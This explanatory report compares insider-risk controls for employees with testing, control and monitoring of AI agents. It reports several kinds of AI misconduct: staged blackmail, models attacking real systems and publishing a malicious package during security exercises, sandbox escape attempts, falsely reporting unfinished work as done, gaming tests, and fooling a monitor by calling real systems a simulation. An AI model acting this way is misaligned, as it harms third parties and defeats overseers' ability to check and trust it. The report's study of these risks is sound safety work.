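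However, not all employees need watching. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how often a company checked the work of its call center staff. Many employees took advantage when checks became less frequent, but a substantial proportion did not. Employees' responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them. Monitoring that employees resent could therefore reduce the goodwill that keeps some of them honest.

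These results concern petty theft and cheating, which happen often enough to measure. Someone planning a single large fraud may accept a risk of detection that would deter a waiter from pocketing $20. Reputation deters people only if other employers care about it, and many financial advisers who lose their jobs after misconduct soon find other jobs in the industry.

### Watching people who hold secrets

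Colleagues can notice things that no hiring test covers. Michael Allen, a clerk at a US naval air station in the Philippines, photocopied too much, boasted of contacts with foreign agents and spent freely. His coworkers reported him, and investigators filmed him hiding classified documents in his clothes. But two people walked in on Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force spy, while he was photographing secret documents, and each time they apologized for disturbing him. Herbig and Wiskoff cite a poll in which about half of respondents said they would report a colleague's security violation immediately, and the other half said they would speak to the colleague first.

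The government also used to reinvestigate people with high-level clearances about every five years, but these reinvestigations often failed to catch spies. At least six people in Herbig and Wiskoff's database obtained or kept a clearance while spying. One of them, James Hall, passed two reinvestigations despite living lavishly and giving conflicting explanations for his money.

A check can limit harm without identifying a spy. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later, investigators noticed his debts during a reinvestigation and took away his access to secrets. They didn't suspect espionage, and the FBI caught him only in 1998. Judging the reinvestigation only by whether it found a spy would overlook that it cut off a spy's access to new material.

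Continuous vetting replaces reinvestigations on a fixed schedule with automated checks of records, such as arrests and credit files, that flag new information. Herbig and Wiskoff described an early version in 2002 and expected it to find problems sooner and more cheaply. According to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), a US government progress report, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency ended periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with few exceptions.

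ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the new system includes about 948,000 employees of private contractors, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies that it covers about 3.8 million people. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job site for people with clearances, reports about 1.13 new alerts that called for action per 100 people in the last quarter of 2025. If that rate held for everyone enrolled, the system would produce about 43,000 such alerts a quarter. Herbig's 67 cases since 1990 amount to two or three new spies a year, so almost none of the alerts can concern a spy, though many may concern problems worth knowing about.

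The evidence that continuous vetting prevents harm is thin. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* describes a GAO survey in which most agencies said continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money or otherwise helped, but these are the opinions of organizations that run or use the system. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) gives the official measure, which is the number of alerts and the share that concern matters no one, including the employee, had reported. This is a sensible way to tell whether the checks add information, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have done harm without them. Comparing misconduct at agencies that enrolled their staff early with misconduct at those that enrolled them late would be more convincing.

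One drawback is that unresolved alerts have stopped some employees from moving to new jobs, according to ExecutiveGov. An older review, which Herbig and Wiskoff cite, called the military's earlier continuing assessment programs moderately effective. It recommended random checks and more attention to people with access to the most sensitive information.

That second recommendation concerns the job as much as the person. After a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow gave secrets to the Soviets, the Marine Corps stopped sending inexperienced guards to posts in the Eastern Bloc. The Defense Department also cut the number of people with clearances from 4.3 million in 1985 to 2.1 million in 2000. Such measures reduce the opportunity for misconduct without requiring anyone to guess who is disloyal.

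### Which of these supports apply to an AI agent

Pay gives an employee something to lose, but an AI agent has no salary, debts or family to support, so a company can't use pay to keep it loyal or provoke it by cutting pay. Martin and Mercer note that AI systems do not take out grievances on their managers. If they are right, agents lack the motive behind much theft and sabotage. But in the staged tests that Kokotajlo described, models often chose blackmail when they were about to lose their position, so an employer should not rule out something resembling a grievance.

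Those tests are also a reason to doubt that dismissal would deter an agent. Dismissal can still protect the company, because switching off an agent and canceling its permissions stops it from doing more harm. As with the dismissed administrators, the company has to cancel all of the agent's access, including any that the agent has arranged for itself.

An AI agent cannot be threatened with prison, but courts and customers can punish the company that uses it or the developer that made it, which gives those firms a reason to be careful. A developer can also retrain a model after misconduct, and that might change its behavior whether or not the model cares about punishment. But retraining happens only after the harm is done, while much of the value of criminal law comes from deterring crimes.

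Colleagues and continuous vetting also have much less evidence to go on with an AI agent, which doesn't buy a sports car, go through a divorce or fall behind on a mortgage. But a company can observe far more of an agent's work than it could reasonably demand to see of a person's. It can log every command, keep the log where the agent can't change it, and search it without invading anyone's privacy or causing resentment. Someone still has to act on what the log contains, and the volume of alerts about clearance holders suggests how quickly that task can grow.

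Of the measures that keep employees honest, access limits may carry over best to AI agents. A company can give an agent permission for one task and withdraw it an hour later, which would be impractical and insulting with most employees. Martin and Mercer warn that employees tend to accumulate access as they change roles, because nobody cancels their old permissions. The same could happen with agents. An agent might also persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its job, and no access control system is completely secure.

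In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through these problems for an invented company that makes robots to work beside people. Its chief executive wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The researchers drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which evidence would then have to support. The safety case had to show that, over three months, the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million.

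Google DeepMind has published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. One analysis found that this argument assumed the oversight that exists inside Google, which a customer does not receive with the model. A customer who relies on the argument makes a mistake similar to hiring a cashier for a spotless record at a shop where two people counted every drawer, since the shop's checks were responsible for some of that record.

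Barrett and colleagues therefore relied mainly on controls around the agent. In their design, two people review any change that affects safety. Neither reviewer can be the engineer who instructed the agent, and both first examine the code without seeing the agent's explanation. Separate tools test the code in a system that the agent cannot alter, and physical limits on the robot should prevent injury even if bad code gets through. If the model, its supporting software or its permissions change, the agent can only propose changes until it passes new checks. This resembles continuous vetting, except that the trigger is a change in the agent itself rather than a debt or an arrest appearing in a file.

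They then compared the safety case with NPSA's guidance on human insiders. Sabotage was a central risk in both, but the safety case covered leaks of commercial secrets only briefly. It omitted the risks that an agent might influence employees, make a malicious employee more capable, or obtain access for an outsider. The researchers had planned to cover deliberate misuse separately, but they recognized that in a real project this division might have led them to miss important risks.

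NPSA's guidance holds that an insider needs capability, opportunity and motivation. Fair pay, good management and the threat of prison all affect motivation. Barrett and colleagues said almost nothing about motivation, because they assumed that the agent was already misaligned and asked whether the company could catch or withstand what it did. An employer that treated all its staff this way would drive many of them out. With an agent it is a reasonable precaution, since nobody yet has a dependable way to check its motives. But it means relying almost entirely on controls, which are only part of what keeps people honest.

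How well those controls work together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of two reviews misses 10 percent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. If both reviews miss the same changes, 10 percent get through and the second review adds nothing. Barrett and colleagues list shared failures as an unresolved objection to their own case, along with the risk that an agent could act faster than people can respond. They also worry about an agent helping to write the tests or tools used to check its work, which is like letting a bookkeeper choose the auditor.

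The researchers had not yet gathered evidence that any of the new controls worked. They changed what the chief executive had to decide, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing and testing the controls.

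## Whether tests of AI agents predict their conduct in deployment

A company that wants to give an AI agent a network administrator's access has no dependable way to check the agent's motives, but it can read the results of the developer's pre-release tests. Researchers have no settled figure for how well those results predict what agents do at work. The best research comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and mostly concerns chat conversations. It shows that developers can forecast common misconduct fairly well by having a new model answer real past conversations, and that deliberately hard prompts predict it much less well. For agents with wide access, the most informative evidence is a set of security incidents in 2026, because the developer's tests had not predicted them.

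### What a validity coefficient would mean for AI

A validity coefficient shows whether employees with worse test scores behave worse later. A study could calculate one for AI models by giving twenty models the same test, recording their conduct in deployment for a year, and checking whether the models with worse scores misbehaved more. The result would help a company choose between models.

A company that has already chosen a model needs to know where that model will fail. For this purpose, the study would compare kinds of misconduct, or kinds of task, within one model. If, in tests, the model invents search results far more often than it threatens people, the study would check whether it also does so in deployment.

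A test can be good at ranking a model's failings by frequency but bad at ranking models against each other. If twenty models all invent search results more often than they make threats, a test could rank those two failings correctly for every model without showing which model is worst.

Either study needs a record of misconduct in use, which usually only the developer has, and must also allow for the setting. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) attributes an AI system's behavior to the model, the software around it (such as its instructions, memory and tools) and the context, including its users and the people overseeing it. The paper audited ten influential benchmarks and found that most of the evidence concerned single responses. A score on such a test takes little account of the setting, somewhat as a cashier's honesty score would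 if the assessor had never seen the shop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world behavior.

### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, came closest to comparing models the way hiring researchers compare people. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models, and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. Another model counted 19 kinds of misconduct in the replies. For each kind, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their WildChat results and again by their conduct in real ChatGPT use. The two rankings correlated at .57 on average.

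That looks much better than the .15 for integrity tests and employee records, but the two figures are hard to compare because the .15 is based on thousands of people and the other figure on five models from one company, most of them successive versions. Comparisons between pairs of models give a better sense of the accuracy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

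WildChat was also least accurate for the kinds of misconduct typical of agents, where an employer most needs help. Its errors for these six kinds, which include lying about tool use, were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

OpenAI can make better forecasts of a new model's conduct by using its users' recent conversations. Williams and colleagues took recent conversations with the current model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misconduct. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They then tested the forecast by having the same grader check real conversations with the released model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

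Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 cases as equal to a rise from 10 to 100. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misconduct are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4, the last of the three models, the forecasts correlate with the published rates at about .88, but assuming no change from the previous model, GPT-5.2, would have given a correlation of about .87.

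A harder test is to correlate the predicted changes with the actual ones. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is about .40, or about .7 without one very bad forecast. The table shows some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Conduct | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
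| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast anticipated the tripling of false claims about tools, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's record, but it underestimated how often the calculator trick would occur by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product that engineers may be able to fix.

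They also compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The test uses hard prompts, which made earlier models misbehave, and covers only forbidden content such as harassment. In 13 cases, the real rate of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. In three of the other six, neither model had misbehaved on the hard prompts, so the prompts could not predict a change.

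On average, the simulation predicted the new model's rates of misconduct no better than the previous model's rates did. Across all 20 kinds of misconduct, it was closer for 11. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. An employer could reasonably start from the previous model's record and use a simulation to look for signs that the new model behaves differently.

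Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, though they had improved the method after the model's release. That makes the study a fairly good counterpart to a predictive study of employees. Its main weakness is that the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the grader cannot detect some kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. Studies that rely on workers' own reports have the same weakness.

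### Staged tests of agents

The best-known tests of AI agents put a model in an invented workplace and give it a reason to misbehave. The most famous set is Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Some models from every major developer tested were willing to blackmail people or leak company secrets when they had enough freedom to act and met obstacles to their goals. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

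Nobody could calculate how well the tests predicted real cases, because there were none. In the study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it said it believed the scenario was real than when it said it was being tested. This suggests that the tests understated the danger, if the belief the model stated was what drove its behavior.

Developers have since trained their models to do better in such scenarios, which makes a good score harder to interpret. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its general behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that showed other problems in staged tasks, including sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabeling data.

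OpenAI tried to avoid teaching to the test with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests, including some that OpenAI built only after it finished training the model. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
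| The same, with rules on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning or refusal | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on every test, so the results are useful for choosing between the two models. They are much less useful for predicting how often either will misbehave at a particular company, since Astra's rate ranges from 0 to 19 percent depending on the test. Most of the tests deliberately tempt the model, but the coding tasks do not. For those, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and simulated what each model would have done next.

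Even the low rate for those tasks, 0.063 percent, could matter in a large company. If 1,000 agents each finished ten such tasks a day, there would be about six serious flags daily. In one simulated task, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read colleagues' messages without asking. In another, it altered a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code. An employer would call either act a breach of trust if a network administrator did it. OpenAI made these forecasts before release, so only records from real use can test them.

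The zero in the fourth row may also be specific to OpenAI's test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a similar test in which Astra had to solve difficult security problems and internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it attacked such targets in only 2 of 500 runs. A company might conclude that Astra never does this or that it often does, depending on whether it read only OpenAI's result or only the Institute's.

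### When the tests gave no warning

Something close to these scenarios has happened on the real internet. In an assessment updated in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

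In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the exercise were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that would let it continue.

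Earlier tests had not singled the model out, and before release Anthropic had judged its behavior roughly comparable to that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, repeated an assessment that Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, posed "very low alignment risk". Six days later, the company disclosed the first three incidents. In its next card for these models, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty". The earlier judgment may still have been fair for Fable 5, because Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

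Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It built such a test afterward, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 39 percent for Opus 4.8. The new test separates models that had scored about the same on the old tests, but Anthropic designed it around what Mythos 5 had already done. The company also warns that the rates are probably too high because the software running the test tries to provoke misconduct.

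A second new test gave models tasks they could not complete without trying to escape a sandbox, a restricted computing environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
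| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both tests concern reckless persistence with an impossible task, but the rank correlation between the models' results on them is 0. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it behaved worse in the security exercise than five of the other seven models. A comparison of only eight models could easily miss a real relationship. Still, an employer should not assume a model that respects one boundary will respect another.

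Broader tests agree much better. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several developers by their WildChat replies, and compared that ranking with the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging conversations that draw out serious misconduct. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rankings correlated at .97. Perhaps some models behave better in general. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failings, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may instead dominate Petri's overall score. If so, a good overall score would be weak evidence about rare and serious acts. The Mythos 5 case fits the second explanation better.

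Test results can mislead a developer choosing between models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced accepting failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable. That version had scored slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the practice was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

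The incidents occurred in seven runs, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is a rate of about one in 69 million, whereas the staged version produced severe misconduct in Mythos 5 four times out of five. Both figures can be accurate, because few of the 481 million runs gave a model an impossible task and an unguarded way out. The staged test shows what Mythos 5 tends to do in that situation, but a company would still have to estimate how often its own agents will face it.

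### Replaying the moment of decision

Testers can give a model the same opportunity for misconduct a hundred times, changing one detail each time, which an employer can't do with an employee. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7 after it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model's reasoning identified the website as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

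| Change to the record before the replay | Share of replays in which the model engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In the experiment, more proof that the target was real made almost no difference to what Opus 4.7 did, but a plain prohibition stopped it. An employer using Opus 4.7 would therefore do well to spell out which systems are off limits. A prohibition might not stop another model. Mythos 5's behavior barely changed as it became clearer that the internet was real, until the proof was unambiguous.

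Replays can also show when good conduct was luck. In another incident, an unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped at once. When Anthropic replayed the same moment, the model stopped only about 5 percent of the time. Employers can't replay an employee's decisions, so they judge staff on single episodes like this one.

Testers can also look inside a model, though not yet very well. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity for signs that it did not believe its own statements. The results suggested that some statements were more confident than the model's internal state, but the company calls this evidence weak. Employers have even less evidence of this kind about a cashier, but they would need much stronger evidence to clear an agent for sensitive work.

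Replaying one model's record with a different model is less reliable, because the second model has to continue from decisions it did not make. Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in an unrealistic scenario.

### When the model knows it is a test

Job applicants know when they are taking a hiring test, and some adjust their answers. Models can often recognize tests too. In the OpenAI study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 judged whether records of that model's work came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the records from every traditional test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It judged only 5.4 percent of real conversations to be tests, and the share was similar for simulated conversations.

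Models don't always behave differently when they recognize a test, but developers have started to distrust results from tests that a model may have recognized. Anthropic did not report full results from its blackmail scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often mentioned being tested, and the company suspected that it also recognized tests without mentioning them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

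Apollo Research found that Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it suspected a test in the blackmail scenario. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercises, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. A model may refuse to blackmail someone because it recognizes an ethics test, and attack a server because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Tests can therefore make a model look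 better or worse than it would be in deployment. The possibility that it looks worse is little comfort, because a model can also mistake deployment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in the real incident when it called the internet a simulation.

A model may also reason about what its graders want. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of runs in tests for scheming and cheating, but in only 0.12 percent of real conversations. If a model learns to give graders what they want, its test scores will partly reflect its skill at guessing what that is, which may not help its users.

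Testers have relied on a model's written reasoning to detect this, but that method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out its steps, and that its reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct. Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without visible reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In the real incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's references to a simulation. When Anthropic hid only the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

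### Asking a model about itself

The simplest counterpart to an integrity test is to ask a model whether it would cheat, but a model can know the right answer without acting on it. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, makes the point that a model can correctly say that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has a downside. Situational judgment tests for job applicants have the same weakness.

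Questions about a specific act can be more useful, especially when they are precise. When Anthropic stopped Opus 4.7 at points during its attack and asked whether it had permission, the model said yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover one.

Mythos 5 was less forthcoming, and it acknowledged possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. When asked right after a harmful step whether its reading of the evidence was biased, it acknowledged bias only about 23 percent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged the bias almost every time, but they were assessing another model's conduct, and people also recognize a colleague's excuses more easily than their own.

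In its July report, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. These are only a few cases. To match the studies of integrity tests, researchers would have to question many models before deployment and compare the answers with misconduct that someone else recorded afterward.

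### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Running more tests helps find common failures but soon becomes less useful for rare ones. If a model has completed *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Sheahan and Carroll's 100,000 conversations could therefore contain no examples of a kind of misconduct that occurs, on average, three times in every 100,000.

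Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot company that needs the chance of serious harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. To show this by testing alone, the company would have to simulate about 30,000 three-month deployments without a serious failure. This is less impractical for an AI agent than for an employee, because copies of an agent can run in parallel, but every simulation would also have to be realistic.

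Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including it, but a product with 10 million conversations a day would produce about one a day. Their audit for new kinds of misconduct used about 700,000 conversations and could rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. That limit assumes the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times.

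One proposal is to test more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the unusual sample. Suppose that catastrophes occur in 1 in 10 million conversations overall, and that nearly all of them occur in 1 percent of conversations, such as those in which an agent has an administrator's password and an impossible task. Testing 1 million conversations of that kind would produce about ten catastrophes, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that rate by 1 percent gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million.

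Several teams have worked on such estimates, including Jones and colleagues in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) and Angell and colleagues in *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026). The approach gives testers far more information from the same number of trials, but they have to know roughly where to look for the danger. Anthropic didn't know this before its incidents. Old conversations may also contain no trace of a danger that arises only when an agent gets a new tool.

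### Misreporting in everyday work

People who use agents all day see things that tests miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is a detailed account by one such user, who worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long and difficult tasks, the agents often skipped the hard parts, claimed to have finished and made the result look thorough. Given a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without saying so. If the user asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not.

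Asking a second agent to check the work helped, but not reliably. Reviewers sometimes concluded from a write-up that an agent had succeeded when it had cheated, even after the user had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which an agent cheated could also look better than honest ones. A company that used such reviews as its record of misconduct would then record its worst agents as well behaved.

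The author thought that a human colleague who behaved this way would be "pathologically dishonest", and found the models much worse than their system cards had suggested. This is some evidence that the published tests missed a common problem, but it is one person's impression rather than a count. The author also says that the tasks were unusually difficult, hard to check and unlike most people's work. Closely supervised programming probably goes much better. The author gave a 70 percent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year. Astra's results fit that expectation. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra did.

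OpenAI's records show a lower rate of false reporting in ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 committed at least one of the first four kinds of misconduct in the table of forecasts, all forms of false reporting, in 0.3 to 1 percent of replies, depending on how much the four overlap. Kokotajlo's impression of 2 percent for Claude is higher, but he had working agents in mind, and a grader that checks only the final reply may miss many false reports. A company should expect more false reports from an agent on a week-long project than the chat figures suggest, and the agent will also have more chances to hide them.

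*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report their staged tests together with logs of misconduct they have observed inside their own companies. If several developers did this for each new model and counted misconduct in the same way, outsiders could begin to calculate the missing validity coefficient. They would still have data on a few dozen models at most, and only on the misconduct that somebody had noticed.

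## Comparing copies of one model with a workforce of individuals

To choose between agents and employees, a company would need more than a forecast of how often an agent misbehaves, even a perfect one. Unlike 1,000 clerks, who are all different people, 1,000 agents may be copies of one model, and a flaw in one copy may be present in all of them.

### Same average, different spread

Suppose that each of 1,000 employees has a 1 percent chance of committing serious misconduct in a year, independently of the others. On average, ten will commit it. The chance that nobody will is 0.99 to the 1,000th power, or about 1 in 23,000, and the total will nearly always fall between 3 and 20.

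Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a flaw that will make all 1,000 of its copies offend, and that otherwise none will. The expected number of offenders is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 1,000.

An individual employee and an individual copy are equally risky. But a company with 1,000 employees can budget for about ten cases a year, while a company with 1,000 copies will probably have none until it has more than it can handle. A year without an offense is also weaker evidence of safety for the copies. It would be strong evidence that the employees were safer than the company had thought, but the company should expect such a year from the copies even if its estimate of their risk was right.

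Shared flaws do have one advantage, because testers who find a flaw in one copy have found it in all of them, and the developer can repair every copy at once. In a workforce, dismissing one dishonest clerk leaves any other dishonest clerks in place.

Insurers already distinguish between these risks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from an agent that one company used, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure upstream, such as in a model that many companies share. A report he co-wrote put the direct losses from a severe AI event at around $100 billion, a figure that Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* calls a risk scenario and not a forecast.

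### Between the extremes

Real workforces lie somewhere between these two cases. Copies receive different instructions, tools and tasks, so a flaw may show up in only some of them. Employees share managers, pay schemes and bad habits, so they are not fully independent either. If the average chance of misconduct is $p$, and the conduct of any two workers correlates at $\rho$, the share of $n$ workers who offend has a standard deviation of

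$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

Adding workers shrinks the fraction but leaves the $\rho$ in front of it unchanged. With 1,000 independent workers and a 1 percent risk, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. With a correlation of .10, it is about 3.2 points, and employing a million workers would barely reduce it. The table shows the effect of correlation for 1,000 workers, assuming that the shared part of the risk follows a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions.

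| Correlation between any two workers | Chance that nobody offends | Chance that 100 or more offend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| .01 | 9% | Under 0.01% |
| .10 | 65% | 2.6% |
| .50 | 93% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% |

Copies don't have to be identical for their offenses to cluster. With a correlation of .10 between copies, most years have no offenders, but about one year in 40 has at least 100.

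Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for serious misconduct, but some research on ordinary mistakes gives some idea of how similarly copies behave. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Several runs of the same model can agree on a wrong answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently each time it tried a hard task. Automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong, and about 70 percent of those were real errors rather than differences in wording. A company that trusted whatever several copies agreed on would accept such errors with extra confidence.

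Using models from different vendors, as Martin and Mercer suggest, should help, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models that found roughly 60 percent agreement on incorrect answers. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree only a third of the time.

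Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), examined the consequences for the financial system in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their mathematical model, agents built on the same AI model share a risk that does not shrink as more agents are added. Dividing the agents into separate groups can limit how far a problem spreads between them, but it does not remove this shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove it either, and that institutions need to depend less on any single AI model. Their numbers are only illustrative, and part of their argument assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption may not hold for a company that requires a person's approval before such actions.

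### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also become more alike after deployment if they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

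Other agents can learn how to pass the test from a cheat in the record, and can infer from the "accepted" label that cheating is allowed. To separate these influences, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed how it was described in the record. When it was labeled accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. When the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater, 68 percent still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw one cheated too. Catching a cheat therefore doesn't reliably stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it.

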